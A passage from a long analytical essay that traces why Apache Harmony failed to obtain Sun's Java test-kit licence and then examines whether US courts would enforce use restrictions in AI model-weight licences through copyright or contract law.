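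Apache also had good reason to object before signing the test-kit licence. Under section 15 of the JSPA, if a member has a separate Java licence with Sun, the IP terms of that licence prevail in any conflict. If Apache had signed first and complained afterwards, Sun could have replied that Apache had accepted the limit and that it overrode the earlier promise.

Magnusson gave Sun 30 days to offer an acceptable licence or publicly explain why it could not. No court ever decided whether Sun had broken the agreement. Four years later, the dispute came up only as evidence in Oracle's lawsuit against Google over the Android phone system. In May 2011, the Apache Software Foundation (2011) announced that Oracle's lawyers in that case had subpoenaed its documents about the failed attempt to license the test kit.

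## Why Harmony was retired

The Apache Software Foundation ended Harmony in November 2011, a little over five years after it asked Sun for the Java test kit. Neither Sun nor Oracle offered a licence that Apache would accept. But Harmony had lost about half its active developers by the end of 2008, and in 2010 IBM, its main corporate sponsor, moved its effort to another project. Sun's field-of-use restriction therefore explains only part of Harmony's end, although it contributed to IBM's departure.

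### From the first request to Sun's reply

Harmony's developers had reason to expect a usable licence. *JCP* (Colebourne, 2011) quotes a blog post that Graham Hamilton, the Sun vice-president responsible for Java, wrote in May 2005, the month the project began. Hamilton doubted that the world needed a second version of Java SE but wrote that Sun had designed its licensing rules to allow independent open-source versions. In its October 2006 business terms for Java SE 6, Sun also promised that nothing in the licensing would prevent such projects from using standard open-source licences.

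Apache asked for the kit in August 2006. Its board minutes, quoted in Colebourne's *No Java SE 7* (2009), record that in October Magnusson had seen one draft and expected the same terms as in Apache's licence for the enterprise edition. By January 2007, he was reporting unacceptable terms and a near impasse.

Apache tried twice to resolve the dispute privately before it published its letter. Magnusson took the question to the executive committee of the Java Community Process (JCP), whose members vote on new Java specifications. He first described a hypothetical case without naming Sun, and an informal poll favoured Apache's position. Apache also asked the Software Freedom Law Center, which advises open-source projects, to check its reading of the rules and speak to Sun. The lawyers agreed with Apache but could not persuade Sun.

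The open letter of 10 April 2007 gave Sun 30 days. Simon Phipps, who spoke for Sun on open source, responded in a blog comment that the matter was "very complex" and that only quiet discussion between Sun and Apache could resolve it. The Eclipse Foundation's *A Response from Sun* (2007) reproduces his comment. In July, Magnusson told Apache's board that Sun had still not replied officially. Sun presented its position to the executive committee in August, according to the JCP's *Executive Committee Meeting Report* (2007).

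That month a Sun spokesperson denied any breach of the JSPA. In InfoQ's *Sun Releases JCK to OpenJDK and its Derivatives*, the spokesperson said Sun was offering Apache the same terms as companies that built their own versions of Java, except that Apache would get the kit, the Java brand and technical support for free. If accurate, this was a good answer to the charge of discrimination. The offer was also more generous than Sun's earlier business terms, which had promised non-profits neither support nor trademark rights, but it kept the limit on use.

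### Free tests for OpenJDK

In November 2006, Sun announced that it would release its own Java implementation under version 2 of the GPL. This code became the basis of the OpenJDK project. In August 2007, Sun offered the test kit to developers of OpenJDK versions on two main conditions. Their software had to be "substantially derived" from OpenJDK, and they had to release it under the same GPL version.

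Harmony met neither condition. OpenJDK's governance board asked Sun about a hybrid combining Harmony's library with HotSpot, Sun's virtual machine. According to OpenJDK's *Governance Board Minutes* (2007), the hybrid would contain enough Sun code to qualify, but its developers would have to release the whole hybrid under GPL version 2. Sun, Apache and the Free Software Foundation considered the Apache licence incompatible with that version. Most board members wanted Sun to open the tests to every implementation eventually, though they welcomed the new licence as a large step.

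Oracle has kept this arrangement. It still offers the kit at no charge for code derived from OpenJDK, according to OpenJDK's *Gaining Access to the JCK*. Independent implementers can buy a commercial licence. Inside Java's *The OpenJDK Community TCK License Agreement (OCTLA)*, Oracle's account of the programme, gives IBM's J9 as an example of an independent implementation. Harmony fitted neither group, because its code was independent but its developers wanted to give it away under a permissive licence.

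### Resolutions that could not bind Sun

Most members of the JCP's two executive committees sided with Apache. One committee covered standard and enterprise Java, and the other covered Java on phones and other small devices. In September 2007, both voted on a motion that test-kit licences must not use field-of-use limits to restrict compatible implementations, and that licences with such limits did not meet the requirements of the JSPA. Each committee passed it by 13 votes to 1 (JCP, 2007). The chair then announced that the programme office, a department of Sun, would take no further action.

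In December 2007, the standard and enterprise committee asked Sun to propose a specification for Java SE 7 and to offer Apache and others test kits without field-of-use limits. The JCP's *Executive Committee Meeting Summary* (2007) lists ten votes in favour and four abstentions, by Sun, Hewlett-Packard, Red Hat and IBM. IBM's abstention is surprising because IBM was paying engineers to work on Harmony.

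The committees voted on the September motion again in 2009, and the JCP (2009) announced the result on 7 April. The standard and enterprise committee passed it by 15 votes to 1 and the small-device committee by 14 to 1. Sun cast both votes against it. Oracle voted for the motion in both years and for the December request.

None of these votes changed Sun's terms. Colebourne explained that the JCP was a set of separate contracts between Sun and each member, not an organisation. The committee could give its opinion of Sun's contract with Apache but could not enforce it. The Eclipse Foundation, a committee member, made the same point in October 2010, calling the matter a contract dispute between Apache and the owner of Java. Apache could have sued but never did.

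The committee could approve or reject new specifications. From mid-2007, Apache voted against every specification that Sun proposed to lead, but too few members joined it to block any. Sun still held back Java SE 7. In December 2007, Magnusson asked Sun to propose it without the limits and offered to have Apache lead the work if Sun would not. No proposal reached the committee until late 2010, so the dispute delayed Java itself as well as Harmony.

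### Oracle's final refusal

Oracle agreed to buy Sun in April 2009 and completed the purchase in January 2010. In August 2010, it sued Google over Android, which used Harmony's library. The executive committee met in Bonn on 5 and 6 October.

Don Deutsch, representing Oracle, told the meeting that Oracle could not grant Apache a test-kit licence and that this decision would never change. According to the minutes, published in December (JCP, 2010), Mike DeNicola of Fujitsu asked whether Oracle was refusing any licence or only one without field-of-use limits. Ken Glueck of Oracle replied that Oracle's position was the same as Sun's. Apache could presumably still have had the kit if it had accepted the limits.

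Josh Bloch of Google reminded Oracle that it had voted to call such limits a breach of the JSPA, and asked twice whether it still thought so. Glueck said Oracle was not prepared to answer a legal question. Doug Lea, a computer scientist who sat on the committee as an individual, suggested that Oracle change the agreement so that members would not have to approve a breach. Several members thought this could take months or years. Lea later resigned over the issue.

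DeNicola, who had helped write the JSPA, gave an account of its drafting that hurt Apache's case. He recalled that when the dispute began, committee members had said they removed restrictions from the specification licence but "overlooked the TCK license" (the test-kit licence). Sun's lawyers had concluded that the agreement did not restrict what a test-kit licence could contain. The members' admission makes that reading look less like a pretext, though the agreement's wording could still favour Apache. Colebourne disagreed, because Hamilton's post and the 2006 business terms suggested to him that Sun had adopted this reading only after it came to regret the deal.

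### The case for refusing

Oracle's stated reason was the danger of a fork, a version that develops separately from the original and may stop running the same programs. Even if Harmony passed every test, a company could change its code and ship something that no longer met the specification, and Apache's licence provided no way to prevent this. When SAP voted on Java SE 7, it reported that Oracle had given the committee the same explanation, saying that nobody could enforce compatibility once people shared code under a permissive licence.

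The concern was reasonable because Google had already built Android with code from Harmony without claiming that the result was compatible with Java. Deutsch compared Android to the case that had led Sun to sue Microsoft some years earlier.

The GPL did not prevent forks either. Sun had told OpenJDK's board that a developer could ship an incompatible version as a finished product, as long as nobody called it compatible or put the Java logo on it. Michael Bechauf of SAP asked in Bonn whether OpenJDK posed the same risk as Harmony. Adam Messinger of Oracle replied that every open-source project could fork, but that OpenJDK's licence made forking less attractive commercially. Because the GPL obliges distributors to share their changes, a company has less to gain from a private fork.

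Messinger's answer explains why Oracle preferred the GPL, but not why the licence would be limited by field of use. Oracle was apparently still willing to license Harmony for desktops, where a company could alter the code just as easily. The limit would also have kept a fully compatible Harmony out of kiosks and phones, so it protected Oracle's sales in those markets better than it protected compatibility. Magnusson pointed out that the enterprise edition already had several competing implementations, some open source, and a healthy market.

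The argument about money explains the limit better. Deutsch observed in Bonn that nobody had offered to pay for Java's assets or for the considerable cost of developing it. Inside Java says that commercial test-kit licences help fund Java's development. A free, tested Harmony threatened that income. Sun therefore had a legitimate business reason for the limit, whether or not the JSPA allowed it.

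Colebourne believed that Sun wanted to protect its income from phone licences, and that Oracle changed sides because of its lawsuit against Google. The timing is consistent with this, but Oracle had a simpler reason to do so, because in 2010 it went from being Sun's customer and competitor to owning the licence income. Colebourne himself had warned in April 2009 that Oracle's earlier votes might have been a competitive move against Sun.

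### The vote on Java SE 7

Oracle proposed Java SE 7 soon after the Bonn meeting, with the field-of-use limit in its test-kit licence. Apache asked the other members to vote against it and threatened to leave. On 15 November, Deutsch replied that Oracle licensed its test kits on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory terms" (Taft, 2010, *Oracle Encourages Apache to Stick with JCP, Java 7*). Taft noted that the statement did not clearly address Harmony's request.

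The ballot closed on 6 December 2010. The JCP's *JSR 336 Ballot Results* (2010) shows 12 votes in favour and 3 against. Apache, Google and Tim Peierls, an individual member, voted against. Peierls had planned to abstain but voted no because Oracle would not answer the committee's questions about the licence.

Many of those who voted yes were unhappy. Colebourne's *Java SE 7/8 passed* (2010) records comments from six of the 12, and all six raised the licensing. Red Hat was "extremely disappointed" with the terms but thought that further delay might split Java. SAP disagreed with Oracle's decision on Apache but accepted its right to license its own property. Credit Suisse wrote that the limits discriminated against open-source implementations. IBM said it generally preferred licences that allow independent implementations, but added that its comment was not necessarily about this licence.

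If those six had voted no, the proposal would have lost by nine votes to six. They may have thought a defeat would achieve nothing, because Oracle had said it would release Java SE 7 with or without the committee's approval. Colebourne concluded instead that members could safely have voted no, because Java would have moved forward anyway. But if Oracle had then carried on without the JCP, the members would have lost what little influence they had.

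In its comment on the proposal, Apache pointed out a contradiction: Oracle described Java SE 7 as suitable for embedded devices but licensed the test kit on terms that kept independent implementations out of them.

Apache resigned from the committee on 9 December, after ten years as a member. In *The ASF Resigns From the JCP Executive Committee*, the Apache Software Foundation concluded that Java specifications were proprietary and available only on terms the specification lead chose. That same day, Oracle asked Apache to reconsider, according to ADTmag's *Oracle Not Winning Popularity Contests* (2010), but it did not offer to drop the field-of-use restriction.

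### Harmony's decline

Harmony reported to Apache's board about every three months, and the Apache Software Foundation's *Harmony* collects these reports. In July 2006, the developers estimated that they had covered 78% of the Java SE 5 programming interfaces, the functions that a Java program can call. They reached 99% by December 2007. A year later, the figure was over 99%, and the project's chair, Tim Ellison, wrote that Harmony was ready to run the tests and claim compliance.

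That figure probably made Harmony look closer to certification than it was. A function can exist and still behave wrongly, and the kit contained tens of thousands of tests of behaviour. According to OpenJDK's minutes, an implementation had to pass every valid test, and developers who had written their own virtual machine could need weeks or months to fix the faults. They often had most trouble with error handling. Harmony had its own virtual machine as well as its own library, so Ellison's team might have had a lot of work left, but they could not find out how much without the kit.

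The reports also show how many committers, the developers with permission to change the code, were active in each period, and how many reported problems the project resolved:

| Report | Active committers | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | About 21 of 30 | Over 570 |
| March 2008 | About 23 of 32 | Over 370 |
| June 2008 | About 22 of 38 | Over 290 |
| September 2008 | About 18 of 38 | Over 125 |
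| December 2008 | About 10 of 38 | 51 |
| September 2009 | About 9 of 39 | Over 60 |
| June 2010 | About 9 of 50 | About 42 |
| September 2010 | About 7 of 50 | About 70 |

Most of the decline came in 2008, well before Oracle's final refusal. Part of it may have been natural, because Harmony had covered 99% of its interfaces and had less left to write. But the virtual machine still needed improvement, and work on it had slowed noticeably by September 2008 and had stopped for at least one reporting period by late 2009. Frustration over the lack of access to the tests may have contributed. In September 2007, the project's chair told the board that access would release "a phenomenal effort" to pass them. OpenJDK also became a stronger rival in 2008, when its first certified builds appeared. The reports do not show how much each of these factors contributed.

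The final decline was much faster. In October 2010, IBM employed about half of Harmony's management committee, including Ellison, and half of the committers who had changed code in the previous six months. By December, some developers had asked to leave the project and others had become inactive. In March 2011, Ellison reported that code changes and bug fixes had fallen to near zero and that the management committee no longer had an active quorum. He planned to step down, and nobody had volunteered to replace him.

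The remaining developers looked for something new to work on and briefly considered a virtual machine for Groovy, a language related to Java, but by September 2011 they had not settled on a purpose. The project voted 18 to 2 for retirement, according to InfoQ's *Apache Harmony Finale*. On 16 November, Apache's board terminated the project "due to inactivity". The one director who voted against wanted more time to work on the announcement.

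### Weighing the causes

Harmony could not achieve its goal because Sun would not offer the Java test kit under a licence that Apache would accept. Most of Harmony's developers were working towards a certified version of Java SE, and Ellison connected the fall in activity with the loss of that prospect in reports on the project. But the refusal alone did not stop development, since Harmony published regular builds for more than three years after the open letter. Apache also turned down the restricted licence that Sun did offer. A project with fewer objections to use restrictions might have accepted it and released a certified Java for desktops.

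IBM's departure best explains the timing of the collapse. On 11 October 2010, less than a week after the Bonn meeting, IBM and Oracle announced that they would collaborate on OpenJDK. Bob Sutor, an IBM vice-president, gave the test kit as the reason. In a blog post quoted in Silicon UK's *IBM And Oracle Join To Support Future of Java*, he wrote that neither Sun nor Oracle had ever planned to give Apache the tests, and that IBM did not want to keep funding an "uncertified Java effort". If Sutor was right about IBM's motives, the company left largely because Apache was refused the tests.

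IBM had other reasons too. Sutor wanted to stop spending time on duplicate projects, and Rod Smith, another IBM vice-president, credited Oracle with making the first call. IBM had its own virtual machine and mainly needed a good library. Reinhold, Oracle's chief architect for Java, wrote in *IBM to join OpenJDK* (2010) that he expected IBM's engineers to work mostly on OpenJDK's class libraries. OpenJDK could therefore give IBM much of what it had wanted from Harmony. Even with a certified Harmony, IBM might eventually have decided that one shared library was cheaper than two.

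OpenJDK probably hurt Harmony more in the long run than the dates of the dispute suggest. Magnusson recognised in December 2006 that Sun's code was more advanced and would give developers another project to join. OpenJDK was free, and its contributors could get the test kit. InfoQ reports that Harmony's virtual machine was slower than HotSpot and that few people used Harmony outside demonstrations. OpenJDK was a poor fit for companies that wanted to keep their changes secret. Harmony could have served them, but many of them made devices, which Sun's field-of-use restriction excluded.

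Oracle's lawsuit against Google mattered most to whether Harmony would make an uncertified release. Apache's board was willing to support one, but the developers doubted that anyone would use it, and in December 2010 Ellison cited the lawsuit as a sign of the risk to users. The refusal made this fear worse, because an uncertified release came without the patent and copyright permissions. But the lawsuit cannot explain Harmony's earlier decline, because the project had only about seven active committers by September 2010, when the lawsuit was a month old.

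If Sun had dropped the field-of-use restriction in 2007, Harmony would probably have lasted longer. IBM would have lost its main stated reason for leaving, and users would have had less to fear from patents. Harmony still might not have become popular, because it would have competed with a faster and better-funded version of Java that was also free. The evidence supports the claim that the restriction kept Harmony from its goal and hastened its end, but not that Harmony would otherwise have thrived.

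### Android and the Supreme Court

Google had used Harmony's library in Android under the Apache licence, and continued to maintain its own copy after Apache retired the project. Phones were among the products that Sun's limit excluded, so Harmony's code succeeded in a field that Sun had tried to reserve. Google had not accepted Sun's test-kit terms and did not claim that Android was compatible Java. Google later replaced the library with code from OpenJDK.

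Google relied on the Apache licence for Harmony's code, but Apache could not license Oracle's rights to it. Oracle's lawsuit originally cited seven patents. Two remained at trial in 2012, and the jury found that Google had infringed neither. Certification would mainly have given Harmony's users patent rights, so the patent threat to uncertified users turned out to be weaker than it had seemed, at least for Google and those two patents.

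Sun's public promises also came up in that trial. Colebourne had suggested that Google might be helped by estoppel, a legal rule that can stop someone from going back on a promise after another person has relied on it. The jury found that Sun's and Oracle's conduct had given Google reason to believe it needed no licence, but that Google had not relied on this when it developed Android.

The copyright dispute lasted until 2021. Google had copied about 11,500 lines from Java SE, which programmers need for calling its ready-made functions. The US Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that this copying was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc*, the Court relied on the fact that the lines let programmers apply their existing skills in a new kind of program. The U.S. Copyright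 Office's summary adds that the Court thought the public would suffer if Oracle had too much control over new applications.

In the Court's opinion, Justice Breyer assumed without deciding that copyright covers software interfaces, as Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle*. This leaves some doubt about projects like Harmony, because an independent version of Java has to contain many of the same lines for existing programs to run on it. Google had built a new system for phones, while Harmony was meant to do the same job as Sun's Java on the same computers, so a court might find Harmony's use less transformative.

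The ruling also left open whether Sun could limit the field of use. Google had never agreed to the test-kit licence, so the Court had no reason to consider whether the licence's limits were valid, bound Apache's users, or breached the JSPA. It decided only that Google did not need Oracle's permission to copy those lines.

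## Whether a court would enforce a use restriction on model weights

A US court would probably not treat a forbidden use of model weights as copyright infringement, and it could enforce the ban as a contract only against someone who had agreed to it. This is a prediction, because no court has decided such a case and a judge would have to reason from cases about software, databases and websites. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reported that no developer had sought damages or a court order under its terms, although users regularly broke them.

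Suppose a developer releases a model under the BigScience licence. A start-up fine-tunes it on medical text and republishes it with the licence attached. A stranger copies the start-up's files to another download site but leaves out the licence. A telehealth company in California downloads the files from that site and uses them to interpret patients' blood tests, which the licence forbids. The developer then sues.

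### Whether anyone owns the weights

US copyright protects original expression by a human author, not effort. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory, however much work had gone into it. The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code it is the weights* describes weights as the largest single investment in building a model, but that investment would not help the developer claim copyright in an American court.

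The main argument against copyright is that nobody writes the weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, and an automated process then sets billions of individual numbers. Henderson and Lemley compare the engineers to people who prompt an image generator, whom the Copyright Office likens to clients instructing a commissioned artist. Such a client does not become the author of the painting. In 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an author must be human. But Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of an image, while a developer would name its engineers.

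The developer could reply that training a model is like taking a photograph, because both involve making choices and leaving the rest to a machine. In 1884, the Supreme Court held that a portrait of Oscar Wilde was the photographer's own work because he had chosen the pose, costume and lighting, even though a camera formed the image. The comparison is weak for a large model, because no engineer can foresee what another million web pages will do to a particular weight, whereas the photographer could foresee how his choices would look in the picture. It is a little better for the start-up, if its staff wrote the training examples by hand to get particular answers.

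A second argument is that weights are functional. The Copyright Act excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights determine which calculations a computer performs. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) also considers weights functional rather than expressive, and argues that companies use contracts to make up for the missing copyright protection. But computer programs are functional too, and courts have long treated wholesale copying of object code, the ones and zeros a machine runs, as infringement. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of text that a programmer wrote, while weights have no such original. That is a good answer, but it relies on authorship again. Being functional would not by itself exclude weights from copyright, since it does not exclude object code.

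The developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation, a work whose originality lies in the selection and arrangement of its contents. Automatically filtering everything available on the web involves little creative selection. Even if the dataset qualified as a compilation, the developer would have to show that the model was substantially similar to it, and a file of numbers rarely resembles a collection of documents.

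A developer could get around these problems by writing some text of its own and training the model until it memorised that text, so that anyone who copied the weights would copy the text too. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) says that if a model contains a copy in the legal sense, downloading openly released weights to a company's server makes another copy. It adds that the Copyright Office treats anything contained in weights as a fixed copy, though the Office cited no case for this. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would make this argument, because writers and musicians are using it against developers. In a German case decided in 2026, the AI music company Suno argued that its weights held only "mathematically learnt patterns", according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*. A company that has used this defence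 will find it awkward to claim later that its weights contain creative expression.

Copyright probably protects the software supplied to run a model, but that gives the developer little control, because many other programs can load the same weights.

Other kinds of right do not fill the gap either:

- **Trade secrets** end with publication. Someone who stole unreleased weights might be liable, but this developer put the files online itself. Trade secret law also allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully.
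- **Patents** would suit a use restriction best, since a patent covers use as well as copying and binds people who never saw a licence. But a developer can patent only an invention, such as a new training method. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the federal appeals court for patent cases rejected patents that merely applied generic machine learning to a new kind of data. A patent on reading blood tests with an ordinary language model would probably fail for the same reason.
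- **The EU database right** protects substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data. It covers collections of independent items that people can consult individually, and a single weight means nothing outside its network. The EU's highest court has also excluded investment in creating data, which is a fair description of training. In any case, the right belongs only to makers based in the EU.

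The telehealth company probably needed no permission to copy the weights, so the developer has no copyright licence to enforce. But a court could disagree, and the wording of the licence would then matter a great deal.

### Condition or promise

If copyright covers the weights, the developer will want to show that the medical ban is a condition of the licence, because breaching it could then be copyright infringement. Two American appeals court decisions set out the tests for this.

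*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software for controlling model railways. Katzer's company copied files from Jacobsen's project into a commercial product without the credits and notes on changes that the licence required. The trial judge treated those requirements as promises, but the appeals court for patent cases held that they were conditions. The licence allowed people to copy and modify the files "provided that" they met the requirements, and under California contract law, which the court was applying, those words usually create a condition. Henderson and Lemley cite the case as authority that open-source terms can be "enforceable copyright conditions".

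*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) added a second requirement. MDY sold a bot that played Blizzard's online game *World of Warcraft* automatically, and Blizzard's terms forbade bots. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that breaking a licence term is copyright infringement only if the term limits the scope of the licence and the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing. It therefore found that players who used the bot had broken their contract with Blizzard but had not infringed its copyright.

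The court was not persuaded by Blizzard's point that a computer copies the game into memory whenever someone plays it. It reasoned that this argument would let a software owner turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by making the licence conditional on avoiding it. A behavioural use clause makes a licence conditional in almost exactly this way.

The BigScience licence contains both kinds of term. Its duty to pass on the bans follows the words "provided that", as in *Jacobsen*, and distribution is an exclusive right, so this term meets both tests. If copyright protects the weights, the stranger who put the files on the mirror without the licence would therefore infringe.

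The medical ban is worded as a promise, though the developer could argue that the general grant is subject to every term of the licence, including the ban. BigCode's wording makes that argument easier, but the ban fails the second test under either wording. Interpreting a blood test is not copying, adapting or distributing the model, and under *MDY*, loading the weights into memory to run the model does not change that.

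The developer has a better argument based on the download. The telehealth company copied the weights in order to interpret blood tests, and a licence to copy for permitted purposes need not cover copying for a forbidden one. This ties the ban to the exclusive right to copy. The argument would not work against a company that downloaded the model for translation and later decided to use it on blood tests, so infringement would depend, oddly, on the company's purpose at the time of the download. A court outside the Ninth Circuit could also decline to follow *MDY* and rely on the word "condition" alone.

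Sun had faced the same distinction before its dispute with Apache, when it sued Microsoft for shipping an incompatible version of Java. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Sun first had to show that its compatibility terms limited the licence rather than being separate promises. The trial judge then decided that they were separate promises.

If copyright protects the weights, the telehealth company would still have needed permission to download them, because downloading makes a copy. It could rely on the BigScience licence, which is open to anyone, but it would then have accepted the ban too. If it denied accepting the licence, it would have no permission. Courts can enforce ordinary open-source licences against strangers for this reason. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, the company can ignore the licence without infringing copyright.

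### If only a contract remains

#### Agreement and third parties

A contract requires agreement. Henderson and Lemley describe how the Ninth Circuit sorted online terms in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). Terms that a user must click to accept are enforceable, while terms that are only posted on a website are not. A sign-in page that mentions the terms near the button falls in between. Meta and Stability AI require a click before downloading Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official repositories, so Meta could probably prove that a direct customer agreed.

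The telehealth company clicked nothing and saw no licence. An older case about a free download, *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), supports the company's position. The appeals court in New York held that people had not accepted terms they could see only by scrolling past the download button. The argument that someone accepted the terms is even weaker if the site doesn't show them at all.

The result could change if the company knew about the licence. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the same court held a business to the terms of a service that it had kept taking data from after repeatedly seeing those terms. Cooley's advice to trace the history of weights obtained through an intermediary is sensible, but a company that follows it may no longer be able to argue that it did not know the terms. Even so, knowing about a contract between two other people does not make a company a party to it. Verio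 took data directly from the company whose terms it had seen, whereas the telehealth company took files from a stranger.

Henderson and Lemley note that courts dislike attempts to bind later owners of goods to promises made by earlier ones, and that the few exceptions involve terms attached to a particular object or piece of software. A licence file that travels with the weights might fall within those exceptions, but the mirror's copy had none. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) calls the lack of downstream enforceability the core limitation of responsible-use licences. This helps explain why the group it describes, which was adapting a standard for public-interest technology to AI, kept its "do no harm" requirement out of the licence.

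The developer could still sue the stranger who ran the mirror, if that person had accepted the licence and could be found. The start-up is not liable, because it attached the licence as promised.

#### Whether copyright law displaces the claim

Suppose instead that the telehealth company had clicked "I agree" on the developer's own page. It could still argue that federal law pre-empts, or displaces, the developer's contract claim, because contract law is state law and the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. The Act can do so even when copyright does not protect the material, because Congress left some material free for everyone and did not want the states to restrict it. The company could therefore make this argument even if the developer had no copyright in its weights.

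The appeals courts disagree about when a contract creates a right equivalent to copyright. *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the most useful case for developers. ProCD sold telephone listings on a disc under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use, and Zeidenberg put the listings online commercially. The Seventh Circuit assumed that the listings had no copyright but enforced the licence anyway, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who make it, while copyright binds everyone. Among the older cases, this is about the closest to model weights, because the licence restricted the use of a freely copyable file of facts.

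The Second Circuit, based in New York, took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius published song lyrics that it did not own, under terms that forbade copying them. Google displayed lyrics taken from the site. The court dismissed the contract claim because Genius was in substance trying to control copying, which copyright law governs.

From Henderson and Lemley's survey, the likely results for two common restrictions are as follows:

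| Appeals court | Approach to contracts | Ban on medical use | Ban on training rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh Circuit | Copyright law almost never displaces them | Survives | Probably survives |
| Second Circuit | Displaces promises that amount to control over copying | Probably survives | Probably fails |
| Sixth Circuit | Looks at what the promise controls; a promise to pay survives | Probably survives | Doubtful |
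| Ninth Circuit | Unsettled | Probably survives | Doubtful |

The medical ban has little to do with copying, which makes it easier to enforce through contract but means it fails as a copyright condition under *MDY*. A term closer to copying is easier to enforce through copyright and harder to enforce through contract. Copyright probably does not cover weights, so developers should care more about whether a term is enforceable through contract, which favours narrow bans on conduct.

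A different form of pre-emption could threaten those bans. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California trial judge, William Alsup, rejected claims by the social network X against a company that collected public posts. He considered whether X's terms conflicted with the purposes of copyright law and concluded that X was building a private copyright system through standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people. Model licences are also standard terms, offered to the whole world. *Contractual Override* (2025) points out that the Copyright Act makes an owner's exclusive rights subject to exceptions such as fair use, which supports Alsup's concern about contracts that remove those exceptions. But Alsup accepted that state privacy laws serve a different purpose and should survive. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on deception or other harm should survive for a similar reason, unless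 a developer is using it to disguise a commercial restriction.

Bans on training rival models face further legal obstacles. Courts may refuse to enforce a copyright that its owner uses to suppress competition. One court did so in 1990 because the owner's software licence barred customers from writing a competing program for 99 years. Antitrust law and state rules against non-compete agreements may also apply. A court would also have little sympathy for a developer that trained its own model on other people's writing without permission.

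Some scholars would go further and change the law. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) see limited potential in better consent procedures and discuss voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Such penalties would make it risky for a developer to copy a long list of bans without checking whether they are enforceable.

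#### What the developer lost

Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the telehealth company had obeyed the ban, it would not have used the model, and the developer would have received nothing, because it gave the weights away and sold no medical licence. The developer's loss is therefore close to zero. It might claim harm to its reputation, but it would have to show that patients or customers blamed it, and to put a figure on the damage.

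Moonshot AI would find it much easier to prove a loss on Kimi K3. If a large host offered the model without the required agreement, Moonshot could cite the share of revenue that other hosts had agreed to pay. It is therefore easier to recover damages for breach of a commercial restriction than for breach of one meant to protect the public, even though judges have better policy reasons to enforce the latter.

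Copyright would give the licensor better remedies. A US court can award up to $150,000 per work without proof of loss if the infringement was deliberate and the owner registered the work in time. But the Copyright Office would probably refuse to register weights if it applied its position on machine-generated material.

The developer would probably prefer an order to stop. Courts grant these orders in contract cases when money is inadequate, and harm that is hard to price helps to show this. But a judge will still want evidence of harm. Jacobsen won his appeal, but a court refused him a preliminary injunction in 2009 because he had not shown any actual harm. Meta could also ask for deletion of the model under its termination clause, while a developer using the BigScience licence could ask the court only to prohibit the medical use.

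### Whether others can sue, or remove the ban

If the developer has no interest in suing, someone else might be able to, because contract law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a promise made for their benefit. Sonar's *Will the new judicial ruling in the Vizio lawsuit strengthen the GPL* gives the example of a person who pays a baker to deliver a cake to their mother. If the cake does not arrive, the mother can sue the baker.

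The non-profit Software Freedom Conservancy is testing this idea on the GNU General Public License. It bought a Vizio television in 2018, found software under that licence inside, and asked for the source code. In 2021 it sued Vizio as a buyer, not as an author of the software. It asks for no money, only for the code that the licence requires Vizio to supply.

Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law pre-empted the contract claim. The federal judge sent it back in 2022 because a duty to supply source code is an extra element that copyright law does not contain. In December 2023, the California state court also ruled that the claim was not pre-empted and let the question of outside beneficiaries proceed, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). Copyright law does not contain a ban on medical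 use either, so both rulings help a developer who relies on contract to enforce one.

The later rulings are mixed. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reports that on 4 December 2025 the judge tentatively ruled that Vizio owed the Conservancy the source code. A tentative ruling only shows how the judge is leaning before the hearing. On 23 December, in Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), she ruled for Vizio on a narrower point, finding that the licence does not require the company to ensure that buyers can reinstall modified software and still have a fully working television. In February 2026, according to Baker Botts, she left for trial the dispute over whether a consumer has the right to sue. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad* gave 10 August 2026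 as the trial date, but the Conservancy's case page gives "late 2026" and lists the case as ongoing.

Even if the Conservancy wins, the decision may not extend to use restrictions. When a third party sues to enforce a contract, California courts ask whether the parties' motivating purpose was to benefit that person and whether the lawsuit fits the aims of the contract. The General Public License is meant to give users source code, so a user has a good argument for being allowed to sue. A ban on interpreting medical results may be meant to protect patients, but it gives them nothing they could ask a court to deliver, so a patient harmed by a wrong result would do better to sue for negligence.

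If a hosting company's contract with a clinic includes the medical ban because BigScience required it, BigScience, as the developer, could argue that the clinic's promise was partly for BigScience's benefit, even though it is not a party to that contract. That would help when a host does not enforce its own terms, which is a gap that pass-through clauses leave. It would not help against the telehealth company, which made no promise to anyone.

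A user might also claim a right to delete the restriction. The owner of the database Neo4j published one edition under the Affero General Public License but added the Commons Clause, which restricts commercial sale. John Mark Suhy, whose company PureThink had been a Neo4j partner, deleted the clause, relying on the licence's right to remove further restrictions, and offered the software as fully open source.

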